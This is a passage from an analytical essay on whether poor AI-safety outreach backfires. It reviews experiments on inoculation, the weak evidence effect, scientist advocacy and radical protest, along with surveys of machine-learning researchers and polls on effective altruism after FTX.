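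Other studies support the general finding. Banas and Rains combined 54 cases in a 2010 meta-analysis. On average, inoculated people resisted a later attack better than untreated people by about 0.4 standard deviations, almost exactly the difference in the Dutch replication. Their advantage over people who had read supporting arguments was about half as large. Some of the individual studies found no effect or a negative one. The protection began to decay after about two weeks. A practised reply that fades within weeks would not by itself explain why the professor of tort law refused to open the paper two years after the workshop.

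### Whether the theory covers outreach

The experiments tested people who already held the belief that the treatment was supposed to protect. Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 students for scoring below 10 on at least one truism, meaning they were unsure of it or disbelieved it. The theory therefore applies to AI safety only if the listener already believes that advanced AI is nothing to worry about. Some law professors firmly believe this. Others have never considered the question, and the theory doesn't apply to them because they have no belief to protect.

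Even a firmly held belief may not be anything like a truism. When Fransen and colleagues tested the truisms from 1961 on a small group of present-day students, none of the truisms reached the required average of 13 points. People who have already heard a belief disputed may have replies ready, and if so, they would learn less from another bad argument against it.

Most outreach also lacks the refutation. In the Dutch study, the essays supplied it, but a workshop speaker thinks his argument is good and has no reason to refute it. A listener can refute it herself, and the original experiment suggests that this works about as well. Some of McGuire's participants wrote refutations and others only read them, and Fransen and colleagues report that the results were the same. The tort professor, who pressed the speaker until he fell back on a film, is therefore fairly close to an inoculated participant,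 unlike the bored colleague beside her who answered email.

The hazard is therefore probably greater with philosophers and lawyers, who look for flaws in arguments as part of their job and are good at finding them. They are also among the people AI safety groups most want to interest.

The experiments may understate the harm because everyone in the results had read the strong argument, whereas the tort professor never read the careful paper. Students received money or course credit for taking part, and Fransen and colleagues excluded anyone who failed simple questions about the strong essays. If the main effect of a bad talk is that people avoid the subject afterwards, experiments like these cannot detect it.

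Because supporting arguments protected the students' beliefs poorly, an official won over by outreach that presented only the case for worrying about AI may drop that view when she first meets a competent critic. This goes beyond the data, since the students had believed in antibiotics and education for years and her belief would be new. But McGuire designed the treatment for this situation, which gives speakers a reason to raise the best-known objections themselves.

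### The weak evidence effect

Research on the weak evidence effect is more relevant to newcomers, because the effect does not require a settled belief. *When good evidence goes bad* (Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, 2011) describes the effect and reports five experiments. In one, people read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, and estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some also read that a bill passed by the Senate offered a $250 tax credit for buying such a car. They gave lower estimates than the rest, even though other people who saw only the sentence about the tax credit rated it as evidence in favour.

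The effect persisted when money was at stake. Brown University, where the three psychologists worked, describes a choice between a guaranteed $10 and $30 if a predicted event happened. One event was a Republican victory in the 2010 House elections. People who read that a Republican in a close race had received an endorsement were less willing to bet on the victory than people who read nothing. People were also less willing to bet that milk would spoil when they learned that the refrigerator had lost power for 30 minutes.

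Fernbach and colleagues think this happens because people focus on the cause they have been given and forget the others. Someone who reads about a $250 tax credit considers whether $250 would change many minds, while someone who reads nothing may think of more convincing causes, such as petrol prices or better batteries. The same could happen if an AI safety group told officials only about a robot uprising and then asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster. Officials who had heard nothing might think of cyberattacks or accidents at power stations and give a higher estimate. Fernbach and colleagues do not consider the effect inevitable, since jurors, scientists and investors often weigh many pieces of evidence together.

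Readers of a LessWrong post about the research, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, suggested a different explanation. People making a case usually offer their best evidence, so if that evidence is weak, they probably have nothing stronger, and it is reasonable to believe them less. Another reader objected that this reasoning suits politics better than questions of fact, where a weak scientific result may be all that anyone has looked for. Fernbach and colleagues had already considered the readers' explanation and said their second experiment ruled it out. Other psychologists later revived it and designed a game to test it.

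### The Stick Contest

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, start from the ordinary rule for updating a belief on evidence:

*P*(state | evidence) ∝ *P*(speaker shows this evidence | state) × *P*(state)

To judge a piece of evidence, a listener has to compare how likely the speaker would be to show it if the claim were true with how likely they would be to show it if the claim were false. A speaker who wants to persuade will normally show strong evidence if they have it, so they are more likely to offer only weak evidence when the claim is false.

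In the game, a judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are on average longer or shorter than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks. One gets a reward if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter", and each may reveal a single stick. The judge knows all this.

Suppose the "longer" contestant reveals a 6-inch stick. If each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches, the chance that the five sticks average more than 5 inches is about 47 per cent before he reveals it. If he picked the stick at random, seeing it raises that chance to about 54 per cent, because it is longer than average. But if he always reveals his longest stick, none of the five is longer than 6 inches. The average can then be above 5 only if the total is within 4 inches of the maximum of 30, and the chance of that is about 3 per cent.

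Barnett and colleagues analysed the answers of 723 people. Each person first predicted which stick from an example set a contestant would choose to show, then acted as the judge. About two thirds (485 people) expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's claim was 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The other 238 people expected something less than the strongest evidence, and their average was 50, so the weak stick backfired only in the first group.

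The experimenters did not assign people to these expectations, so the link is a correlation. People who expected weaker sticks might also have been less attentive or less motivated, although the study included attention checks and many of them gave sensible reasons. A model in which listeners reason about the speaker's motives fitted the answers better than models without this feature, but only slightly better than the best of them. Judges in the game also knew exactly how long a stick could be. A law professor has no such scale for arguments about AI, so she may not recognise a weak one, or may not know how much better a good one could be.

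Barnett and colleagues say that their explanation of the weak evidence effect, in which listeners reason about the speaker, is compatible with other mechanisms, including a failure to think of alternative causes. Both probably occur. Nobody is obviously trying to persuade anyone that milk will spoil, so neglect of other causes is the more natural explanation there. A workshop run by an AI safety group is much more like the Stick Contest. The audience knows what the speaker wants them to believe and assumes that he has brought his best argument, so if he offers a film plot, they infer that the field has nothing better.

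This inference should be easier to reverse than a hardened attitude. If the contestant later revealed a 9-inch stick, a sensible judge would see that she had been wrong about his evidence and change her mind. Similarly, a professor who concluded that there was no good argument should reconsider on reading one. But her conclusion also gives her a reason not to look, because she thinks she has already heard the best the field can do. The damage then depends less on how she would judge a strong argument than on whether she ever comes across one, for example through a colleague she trusts or a journal she already reads.

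### Weak arguments alongside a strong one

Speakers more often add several weak arguments to a good one than offer only weak ones. They assume the additions can do no harm. Obermaier and Koch, in *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), tested this assumption in four experiments. A weak argument should help a little if people add arguments together, but it should make a strong case less persuasive if they average them.

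The experiments used made-up news articles and social media posts about renovating a cultural centre, rerouting a railway, refurbishing a swimming pool and having an annual health check. The railway article's strong argument was that passengers would save half an hour, and its weak arguments were that the line would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. Participants rated each proposal on a five-point scale.

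| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.88 | – | 4.22 |
| Railway | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| Swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
| Health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

The cultural centre experiment came first. Its extra arguments were meant to be weak, but they raised support, the opposite of the result for the railway. Participants had given these arguments middling scores for strength, between 3.1 and 3.3 out of 5, so Obermaier and Koch guessed that only clearly weak arguments lower support. They tested this guess with the health check. Citing a free video about cholesterol and a break from the daily routine lowered support, while citing dietary advice and lower costs for the health system raised it.

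Simple averaging cannot explain this result, because the moderate arguments were also weaker than the strong one and should have lowered the average. Obermaier and Koch suggest that people may treat very weak arguments as irrelevant, but they did not test why the two kinds had different effects. The groups were small, with 36 to 62 people each.

In the railway experiment, people who read only the three weak arguments rated the project 2.70. Those who read the same three and then the strong one rated it 3.47, and those who read only the strong one rated it 3.75. Reading the weak arguments first therefore reduced the strong one's effect but did not eliminate it. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of idea inoculation, in which a listener who has heard a poor case can no longer be persuaded by a good one.

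This evidence is limited because participants received everything from one source in one sitting, with no time to form an opinion and defend it. Obermaier and Koch also chose topics that participants knew little about and had no stake in. They expect that involved readers might judge weak arguments more generously, so the harm could be smaller with people who care about the subject. But a professor whose own expertise is in question might equally be less generous. The results favour cutting the worst arguments from a talk and keeping the decent ones, though lawyers and computer scientists will disagree about which are which.

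### Certainty after resisting an argument

People can keep the same opinion and become surer of it. Social psychologists have measured this by giving people a message against their views and asking how certain they felt after resisting it. Their certainty rose only if they noticed that they had resisted the message and believed it was strong, and it stayed the same if they believed the message was weak. Arguing against a message also made people more certain if it came from an expert, but not if the source had little expertise. The increase appeared mainly among people who had thought about the message carefully.

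Certainty usually makes an attitude harder to change and more likely to affect behaviour. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) accepts this established finding but argues that certainty does not always strengthen an attitude. The paper proposes that certainty amplifies the attitude's main effect, which is often but not always resistance.

These results fit poorly with the popular account of idea inoculation. They suggest that the tort professor would be no surer of her view after hearing a silly argument from an unknown speaker, but would become surer if a famous computer scientist gave her what she took to be the best case for worrying about AI and she thought she had answered it. The results don't contradict McGuire's experiments, which supplied refutations and measured how far a later attack lowered belief. But they do mean that a field cannot avoid the hazard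 simply by sending its best people. If the audience finds a gap in a strong argument, or thinks it has, an eminent speaker may do more lasting harm than a poor one.

The experiments indicate that a weak argument can immediately lower belief in its conclusion, particularly when listeners see the speaker as an advocate, and can make a better argument presented with it less persuasive. Refuting a weakened attack on a firm belief makes that belief somewhat more resistant to later attacks for days or weeks. None of the experiments shows that a weak argument, left unrefuted, makes an undecided person harder to persuade months later, and none used arguments about AI risk.

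A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could recruit several hundred lawyers or officials without settled views on AI and randomly assign them to a poor talk on its dangers, a careful talk on the same subject, or a talk on something else. Three months later, they could send everyone the same well-argued paper and record who opened it and how much it changed readers' views. If people who had heard the poor talk opened the paper less often than those who had heard the unrelated talk, the poor talk would have led them to avoid the subject. If they read it as often but changed their views less, the talk would have made them more resistant to the argument itself. If the two groups did not differ on either measure, the only loss would be the time spent on the poor talk.

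## Experiments on advocacy, credibility and distraction

AI safety researchers who brief officials or teach other professions are frequently advocates too, because people who understand a danger often want something done about it. This advocacy may reduce their credibility. For example, a tort professor at an AI safety workshop might find every argument sound and still trust the speakers less once she learns that they are lobbying for a liability bill. If so, colleagues who have never advocated anything may lose credibility as well. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in studies of climate scientists, protest movements and American voters.

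### Experts who take sides

When John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University set out in 2014 to test whether advocacy hurts scientists' credibility, few people had done so. One of them describes the design in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* They asked over 1,200 American adults to read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from plain information to endorsements of specific policies, according to Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*

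In five of the six cases in Kotcher et al.'s 2017 study, neither Wilson nor his colleagues lost credibility, according to ScienceBlog's news report *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017). Credibility may therefore depend more on which policy a scientist supports than on whether they support one. In the same report, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomes the findings but warns scientists not to take them as permission to say anything they like.

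An experiment of this size can also miss a small loss. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people. Comparing two of them would usually detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but would miss one of 0.15 about two times in three.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found a much larger effect. He recruited 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021 and randomly assigned half to read that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president and half to read about the journal's new visual design. The table gives the effect of the endorsement, in standard deviations, on the 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Donald Trump. An asterisk marks results that chance could easily explain.

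| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05* |
| Asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05* |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05* |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02* |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02* | +0.01* |

The third row matters most for outreach because it records a choice rather than an opinion. While coronavirus cases were rising, Zhang offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had read about the new design asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. The tort professor who left the careful paper unopened made a similar choice.

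*Nature*'s endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of how Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic, and Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more. Scientists who had endorsed nobody also lost some trust, though much less than *Nature* did. Zhang doubts that an endorsement by a less famous journal would have harmed them, because readers may see *Nature* as representing science as a whole.

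### Why the two results differ

Zhang explains the difference with Donner's scale, on which advocacy becomes riskier as it relies more on the speaker's values and worldview. Dr Wilson falls somewhere in the middle because he supported policies, while *Nature* is close to the top because it told people how to vote.

This is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. Participants had no earlier opinion of Wilson, whereas *Nature* already had a reputation that could suffer. Kotcher's participants answered in 2014, and Zhang's answered during a pandemic that had already divided Americans by party. An average over the whole public can also hide a large loss of trust in one group. Averaged over both camps, trust in American scientists fell by only 0.02 to 0.05 standard deviations in Zhang's results, which an experiment as small as Kotcher's would almost certainly miss. To find out how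 much the type of advocacy matters, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the speaker and the audience the same.

Even so, the two results give an AI safety group some guidance. An institute that publishes a case for strict liability resembles Dr Wilson, and probably loses little credibility with most readers. If it endorses a candidate, it should expect to lose the trust of the other side's supporters and win the candidate few votes. Neither experiment covers the many decisions in between, such as whether to support a bill that only one party likes.

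*Out of the labs and into the streets* describes an experiment in which a large American sample read short news articles about climate protests. Whether a scientist joined or endorsed the protest made no difference to any outcome. But every version mentioned what scientists say about limiting warming, and only 29 per cent of participants referred to a scientist's involvement when they described what they had read, so many may not have noticed it.

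### Radical groups and their allies

A careful institute cannot control what other AI safety groups say. Some hold seminars for officials, and others protest outside company offices. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) tested how the public responds to extreme protest, which they define as action that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. They ran six experiments involving 3,399 people in total, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020).

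*The Activist's Dilemma*, a paper from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports six experiments in which participants read about activists who either protested moderately or took extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its cause in five. Sympathy for the cause did little to prevent this. Conservatives turned against anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals turned against anti-Trump protesters who caused a traffic jam. Feinberg and his coauthors think that observers judge such actions immoral, feel less connected to the activists, and stop identifying with them.

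They also surveyed 121 activists in an exploratory study. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and these activists expected it to increase public support. The unilateralist's curse would predict such optimism among the people most willing to act.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Each participant read about two groups. The first used either radical or moderate tactics and had either a radical or a moderate agenda. The second was moderate, and its description was the same for every participant. One experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants, and the other, on climate change, had 1,656.

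| Rating | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for first group (1–7) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for moderate group (1–7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for moderate group (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for moderate group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The moderate group gained a small amount of support from the comparison with the radical group, about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. A group that lobbied and held peaceful demonstrations looked less radical next to people who threw stones at the cars of oil company employees, and participants identified with the moderate group more. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained.

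A radical agenda made no reliable difference to support for the moderate group. On this evidence, a group that only demands a ban on advanced AI would neither help nor harm a moderate group that wants better liability rules, although a group that smashed a company's windows might help the moderate group slightly.

The two papers measured different things, so both can be right about the groups they studied. But their findings conflict on whether radical tactics reduce support for the cause itself. Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for climate policies or animal welfare when a group used such tactics, though their participants had also read about a moderate group, which may have offset some of the harm.

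For AI safety, the 2020 result is the safer guide whenever the audience cannot tell one group from another. Participants in the 2022 experiments read descriptions of two groups with different names, one soon after the other, and answered questions to check that they had understood each. A law professor who hears about a stunt on the news and receives an invitation from an institute six months later has no such help, and may think of both groups as "the AI people". Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast between the groups. They expect the benefit to shrink, and possibly become a loss, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one.

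Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* examined German news media after a disruptive group emerged alongside an established school-strike movement. The radical group's effects on the moderate one were short-lived and depended on the outlet's political leaning. Experiments also show the protest to every participant. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that this removes the main advantage of disruption, which is that far more people hear about it. A protest that loses some support with each viewer could still help a cause more than a march that gets no coverage.

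Public approval is also only one route to a change in the law. Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) asked 120 academics what makes movements succeed, and they rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor. Of these academics, 69 per cent thought disruption effective for well-known causes with high support, but only 30 per cent thought it effective for well-known causes that are unpopular. They also named infighting as one of the most serious internal threats to a movement. A moderate group therefore has a reason to make its own methods very clear to outsiders, but publicly attacking its allies to do so may start a quarrel that harms it more than being associated with them did.

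### Extinction stories and present harms

Some critics in AI ethics have argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. If so, AI safety outreach would damage the field of AI ethics even when it achieved its own goals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

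Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

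As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. Only the result with an asterisk remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

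| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is negative, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce it. People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public care much less about bias or job losses.

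The critics' charge is broader. They worry about journalists' space, research money and legislators' time, all of which are limited. Survey respondents can rate every risk as serious, but a minister with room for one AI bill has to leave something out. The first two studies also asked people to rank risks, but Hoes and Gilardi's main test of distraction uses the separate ratings, which don't require people to choose between risks. They also didn't ask what participants thought of the people issuing the warnings, so the headlines could have made readers more worried about extinction but less inclined to trust the researchers who talk about it.

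In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Based on message tests with 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely, though the sample is about a tenth the size of theirs. But a message that gets people to act may not be the best one for a field to be known by. Officials recruited through warnings about unemployment, for example, may not be interested in working on the risk of AI systems escaping human control. An early message can also be hard to drop, as 80,000 Hours learned from promoting earning to give.

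### Reputations built over years

Dr Wilson was fictional, and participants knew him only from a short biography and one post. A real researcher's reputation depends on years of published work, on how she treats colleagues and on what they tell others about her. This reputation may protect her, because a lawyer who has relied on her analysis for a decade is unlikely to abandon it over one opinion article. It also means she has more to lose.

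An experiment that exposes people to a single statement cannot show whether losses of trust add up. Suppose each public statement lowers trust in a researcher by 0.05 standard deviations. If the losses are permanent, twenty statements would lower it by a full standard deviation. If people forget each statement within a month and she makes four a year, there would be no lasting loss. Measuring trust a few minutes after the first statement would give the same result in both cases. Zhang says that how long the effects he found last is an open question, and he recommends follow-up surveys.

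One of his results suggests that a group's first departure from neutrality may do the most damage, because people come to expect later ones. Before showing participants either message, he asked how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters, those who had thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. A group that still has a neutral reputation may therefore have more to lose than a well-known advocate. An experiment on a well-known advocate could find almost no effect because the loss had occurred years before.

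Surveys of the general public are also a poor way to measure many professional reputations. An AI safety institute may depend on a journal editor, two legislative aides and the head of a law school. If one of them stops returning its calls, a national sample won't detect the loss. These people also talk to one another, so one person's bad impression can reach the others before the institute can correct it. Survey participants answer alone, without hearing what people they respect think of Dr Wilson.

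## Surveys of the people outreach tries to reach

Some surveys cover particular professions instead of the general public. Those of machine learning researchers, who design and train AI systems, are among the most detailed.

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were split on both. Those who disagreed often said that engineers would test the systems and catch the faults, or that nobody would give a system such badly designed goals. About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of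 AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent had done something new at work because of it. These figures suggest that a long private conversation can hold a sceptic's attention, but they don't show which way the beliefs moved, and there was no comparison group.

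Gates also discussed working on alignment with 55 of the researchers, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. The others mostly said that they had different skills and priorities, or that the problem was not theirs to solve. A field-builder could easily mistake these answers for hostility, but a problem that suited these researchers' skills might interest them when a better argument would not.

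### What researchers liked reading

Later in 2022, Gates and Burns tested eight introductions to AI safety on about 28 randomly selected conference authors (*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*). Each researcher read or watched all eight and rated them from 1 to 7 on how likeable, convincing and informative they were.

The surveyed researchers' favourite was "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Joe Carlsmith's talk "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. Gates and Burns think the talk and the essay are excellent and say that effective altruists tend to like them. The surveyed researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis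 on fear.

The exact ranking is unreliable. Steinhardt's posts scored highest for likeability, at 5.7, and a talk by Gates came second, at 5.4. One reader calculated that a gap this large would appear about 29 per cent of the time even if researchers liked the two equally. The researchers also all received the texts in the same order and could see who wrote them. Respect for Steinhardt may have raised his score, and some researchers had exchanged emails with Gates.

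Commenters on LessWrong raised a more serious objection, that people may like a text because it leaves out what they disagree with. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before, but would learn from Gates's talk that alignment was a real area of research. Another replied that a mild introduction might make people more receptive months later. Gates and Burns did not ask whether any of the texts had changed the researchers' minds, so their results don't show which commenter was right.

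The preference for technical writing may not extend to other professions either. Philosophers are unlikely to object to a philosophical approach, and a law professor might find Steinhardt's posts harder to follow than Carlsmith's talk. More generally, people inside a field are poor judges of what will appeal to people outside it, and testing a text on 28 of the intended readers takes fairly little effort.

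### Knowledge of the arguments

AI researchers seem to have heard more about alignment since Gates's interviews. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Among the academics, 70 per cent knew at least a little about the alignment problem. This figure is not directly comparable with the 41 per cent in Gates's interviews, because the questions and samples differed.

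Fewer people knew the more specific ideas. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different aims tend to share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field also asked about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

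| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with some technical terms from machine learning. For example, 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. A researcher can therefore work in AI for years without learning a term, whether or not it relates to safety.

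Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If half of the people who did not reply thought that researchers should be concerned, the true figure would be about 53 per cent instead of 77. Field also warns that advances in AI can quickly make surveys like this out of date, and opinions may have changed considerably since his paper appeared in January 2025.

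### Familiarity and concern

Field found a weak tendency for researchers who knew more about AI safety to be more concerned about it, the opposite of what we might expect if learning about the subject made people resistant to it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 per cent thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But familiarity with the concepts had almost no relationship with agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

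Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. His data fit this explanation and others equally well. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, so concern may have led to familiarity. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the terms because of their work and chose that work because they were concerned.

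These researchers made up about 9 per cent of the sample but could account for most of the correlation. On average, they rated the statement that risks are overstated at 1.57 out of 5, while academics rated it at 3.27. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, which is a guess, the difference between the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.18.

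Idea inoculation could produce the pattern that Field found. A researcher who hears the film version of the argument at a party and dismisses it has no reason to read further. If surveyed years later, she would say that she had never heard of instrumental convergence and that the risks are overstated, and her answers would look like those of someone who had never encountered the subject. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent described the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Distinguishing inoculation from ignorance would require knowing which version of the argument people heard first.

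Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts: an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to rule out chance, and responses to the four texts were similar. The dramatic forecast did not visibly backfire. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Field also measured opinions only immediately after the reading.

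### What researchers say to colleagues

People may also tell a survey things they would not say at work. In a LessWrong discussion, someone who began their research career in a large technology company's AI lab recalled that mentioning the safety of very advanced AI was a social mistake there, even over lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting. Some felt accused of doing harmful work, and others associated the topic with an online community whose politics they disliked.

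This is one person's testimony about one group, which was not working on anything close to human-level AI at the time. The same person concludes much more broadly that most engineers decide which ethical problems are theirs by watching what their peers reward and punish, so convincing arguments have little effect on them. Gates's interviews are some evidence against this, since half the researchers said a conversation about arguments had a lasting effect.

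The testimony suggests one way Field's 77 per cent could be accurate and still make little difference. If each researcher privately thinks the risks deserve attention but expects colleagues to disapprove, nobody mentions the risks, and the silence seems to confirm that colleagues would disapprove. Publishing the survey result in such a lab might do more good than another introductory essay, but it would do less good in a profession where most people really are unconcerned.

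### The measured effect of FTX

None of these surveys measured the reputation of the people making the arguments. Polls about effective altruism from before and after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, in November 2022 provide better evidence. Most of these polls come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement.

Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* (2022) surveyed 6,130 American adults in April 2022. The table compares later surveys with this baseline. The second column gives the share who said they had heard of effective altruism, and the third gives the estimated share who actually had, based on the strictest checks.

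| Survey | Claimed to have heard of it | Had really heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | about 1% |

The checks matter because people often claim to recognise a phrase when they only recognise the words in it. In 2025, 8 per cent of Americans said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the pollsters had invented. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), Rethink Priorities uses its own results to dispute a YouGov poll in which 22 per cent said they were familiar with effective altruism. A poll that asks officials whether they know about AI safety, without such checks, could be wrong by as much.

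So FTX's collapse did not make effective altruism widely known. Most Americans had no opinion of the movement beforehand, and few formed one afterwards. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) gave people who had not heard of effective altruism a short description of it, which mentioned risks from AI among its causes. Of these people, 57 per cent responded positively and only 7 per cent negatively.

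Among people who had heard of effective altruism, 65 to 70 per cent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 per cent negatively, depending on how strictly their awareness was checked. Those who also knew about FTX rated the movement at least a point lower than those who did not. The gap may reflect reputational damage, but people who follow financial scandals may also be more critical of such movements for other reasons. Elsey points out that some people may have heard of effective altruism only through FTX, so telling its existing admirers about the scandal would not necessarily turn them against it. These comparisons also rest on only about 60 to 110 people, or 1 to 2 per cent of the 5,600 surveyed.

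The people most relevant to outreach are probably among this small informed minority. Elsey and Moss found that awareness was higher among people who had attended highly ranked universities, where many law professors and policy staff studied. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), a summary of the early polling, mentions claims that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by the scandal, but includes no survey of them. A commenter asked whether anyone planned to poll machine learning researchers and academics, and the reply was that no such plans were known. The polls also covered effective altruism but not AI safety, so they can't show how much of the damage spread from one to the other.

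### The damage inside the movement

The scandal had a clearer effect on effective altruists themselves. Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 of them in December 2022. On average, their satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the collapse. Thirty-one per cent had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders and public figures, and 38 per cent were less likely to associate themselves with the movement publicly.

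A year later, average satisfaction had fallen slightly further, from 6.99 to 6.77, according to Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*. Of the 398 respondents, 31 per cent had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15 per cent had temporarily stopped promoting EA. People who had left the movement were unlikely to answer, so the real losses may have been larger.

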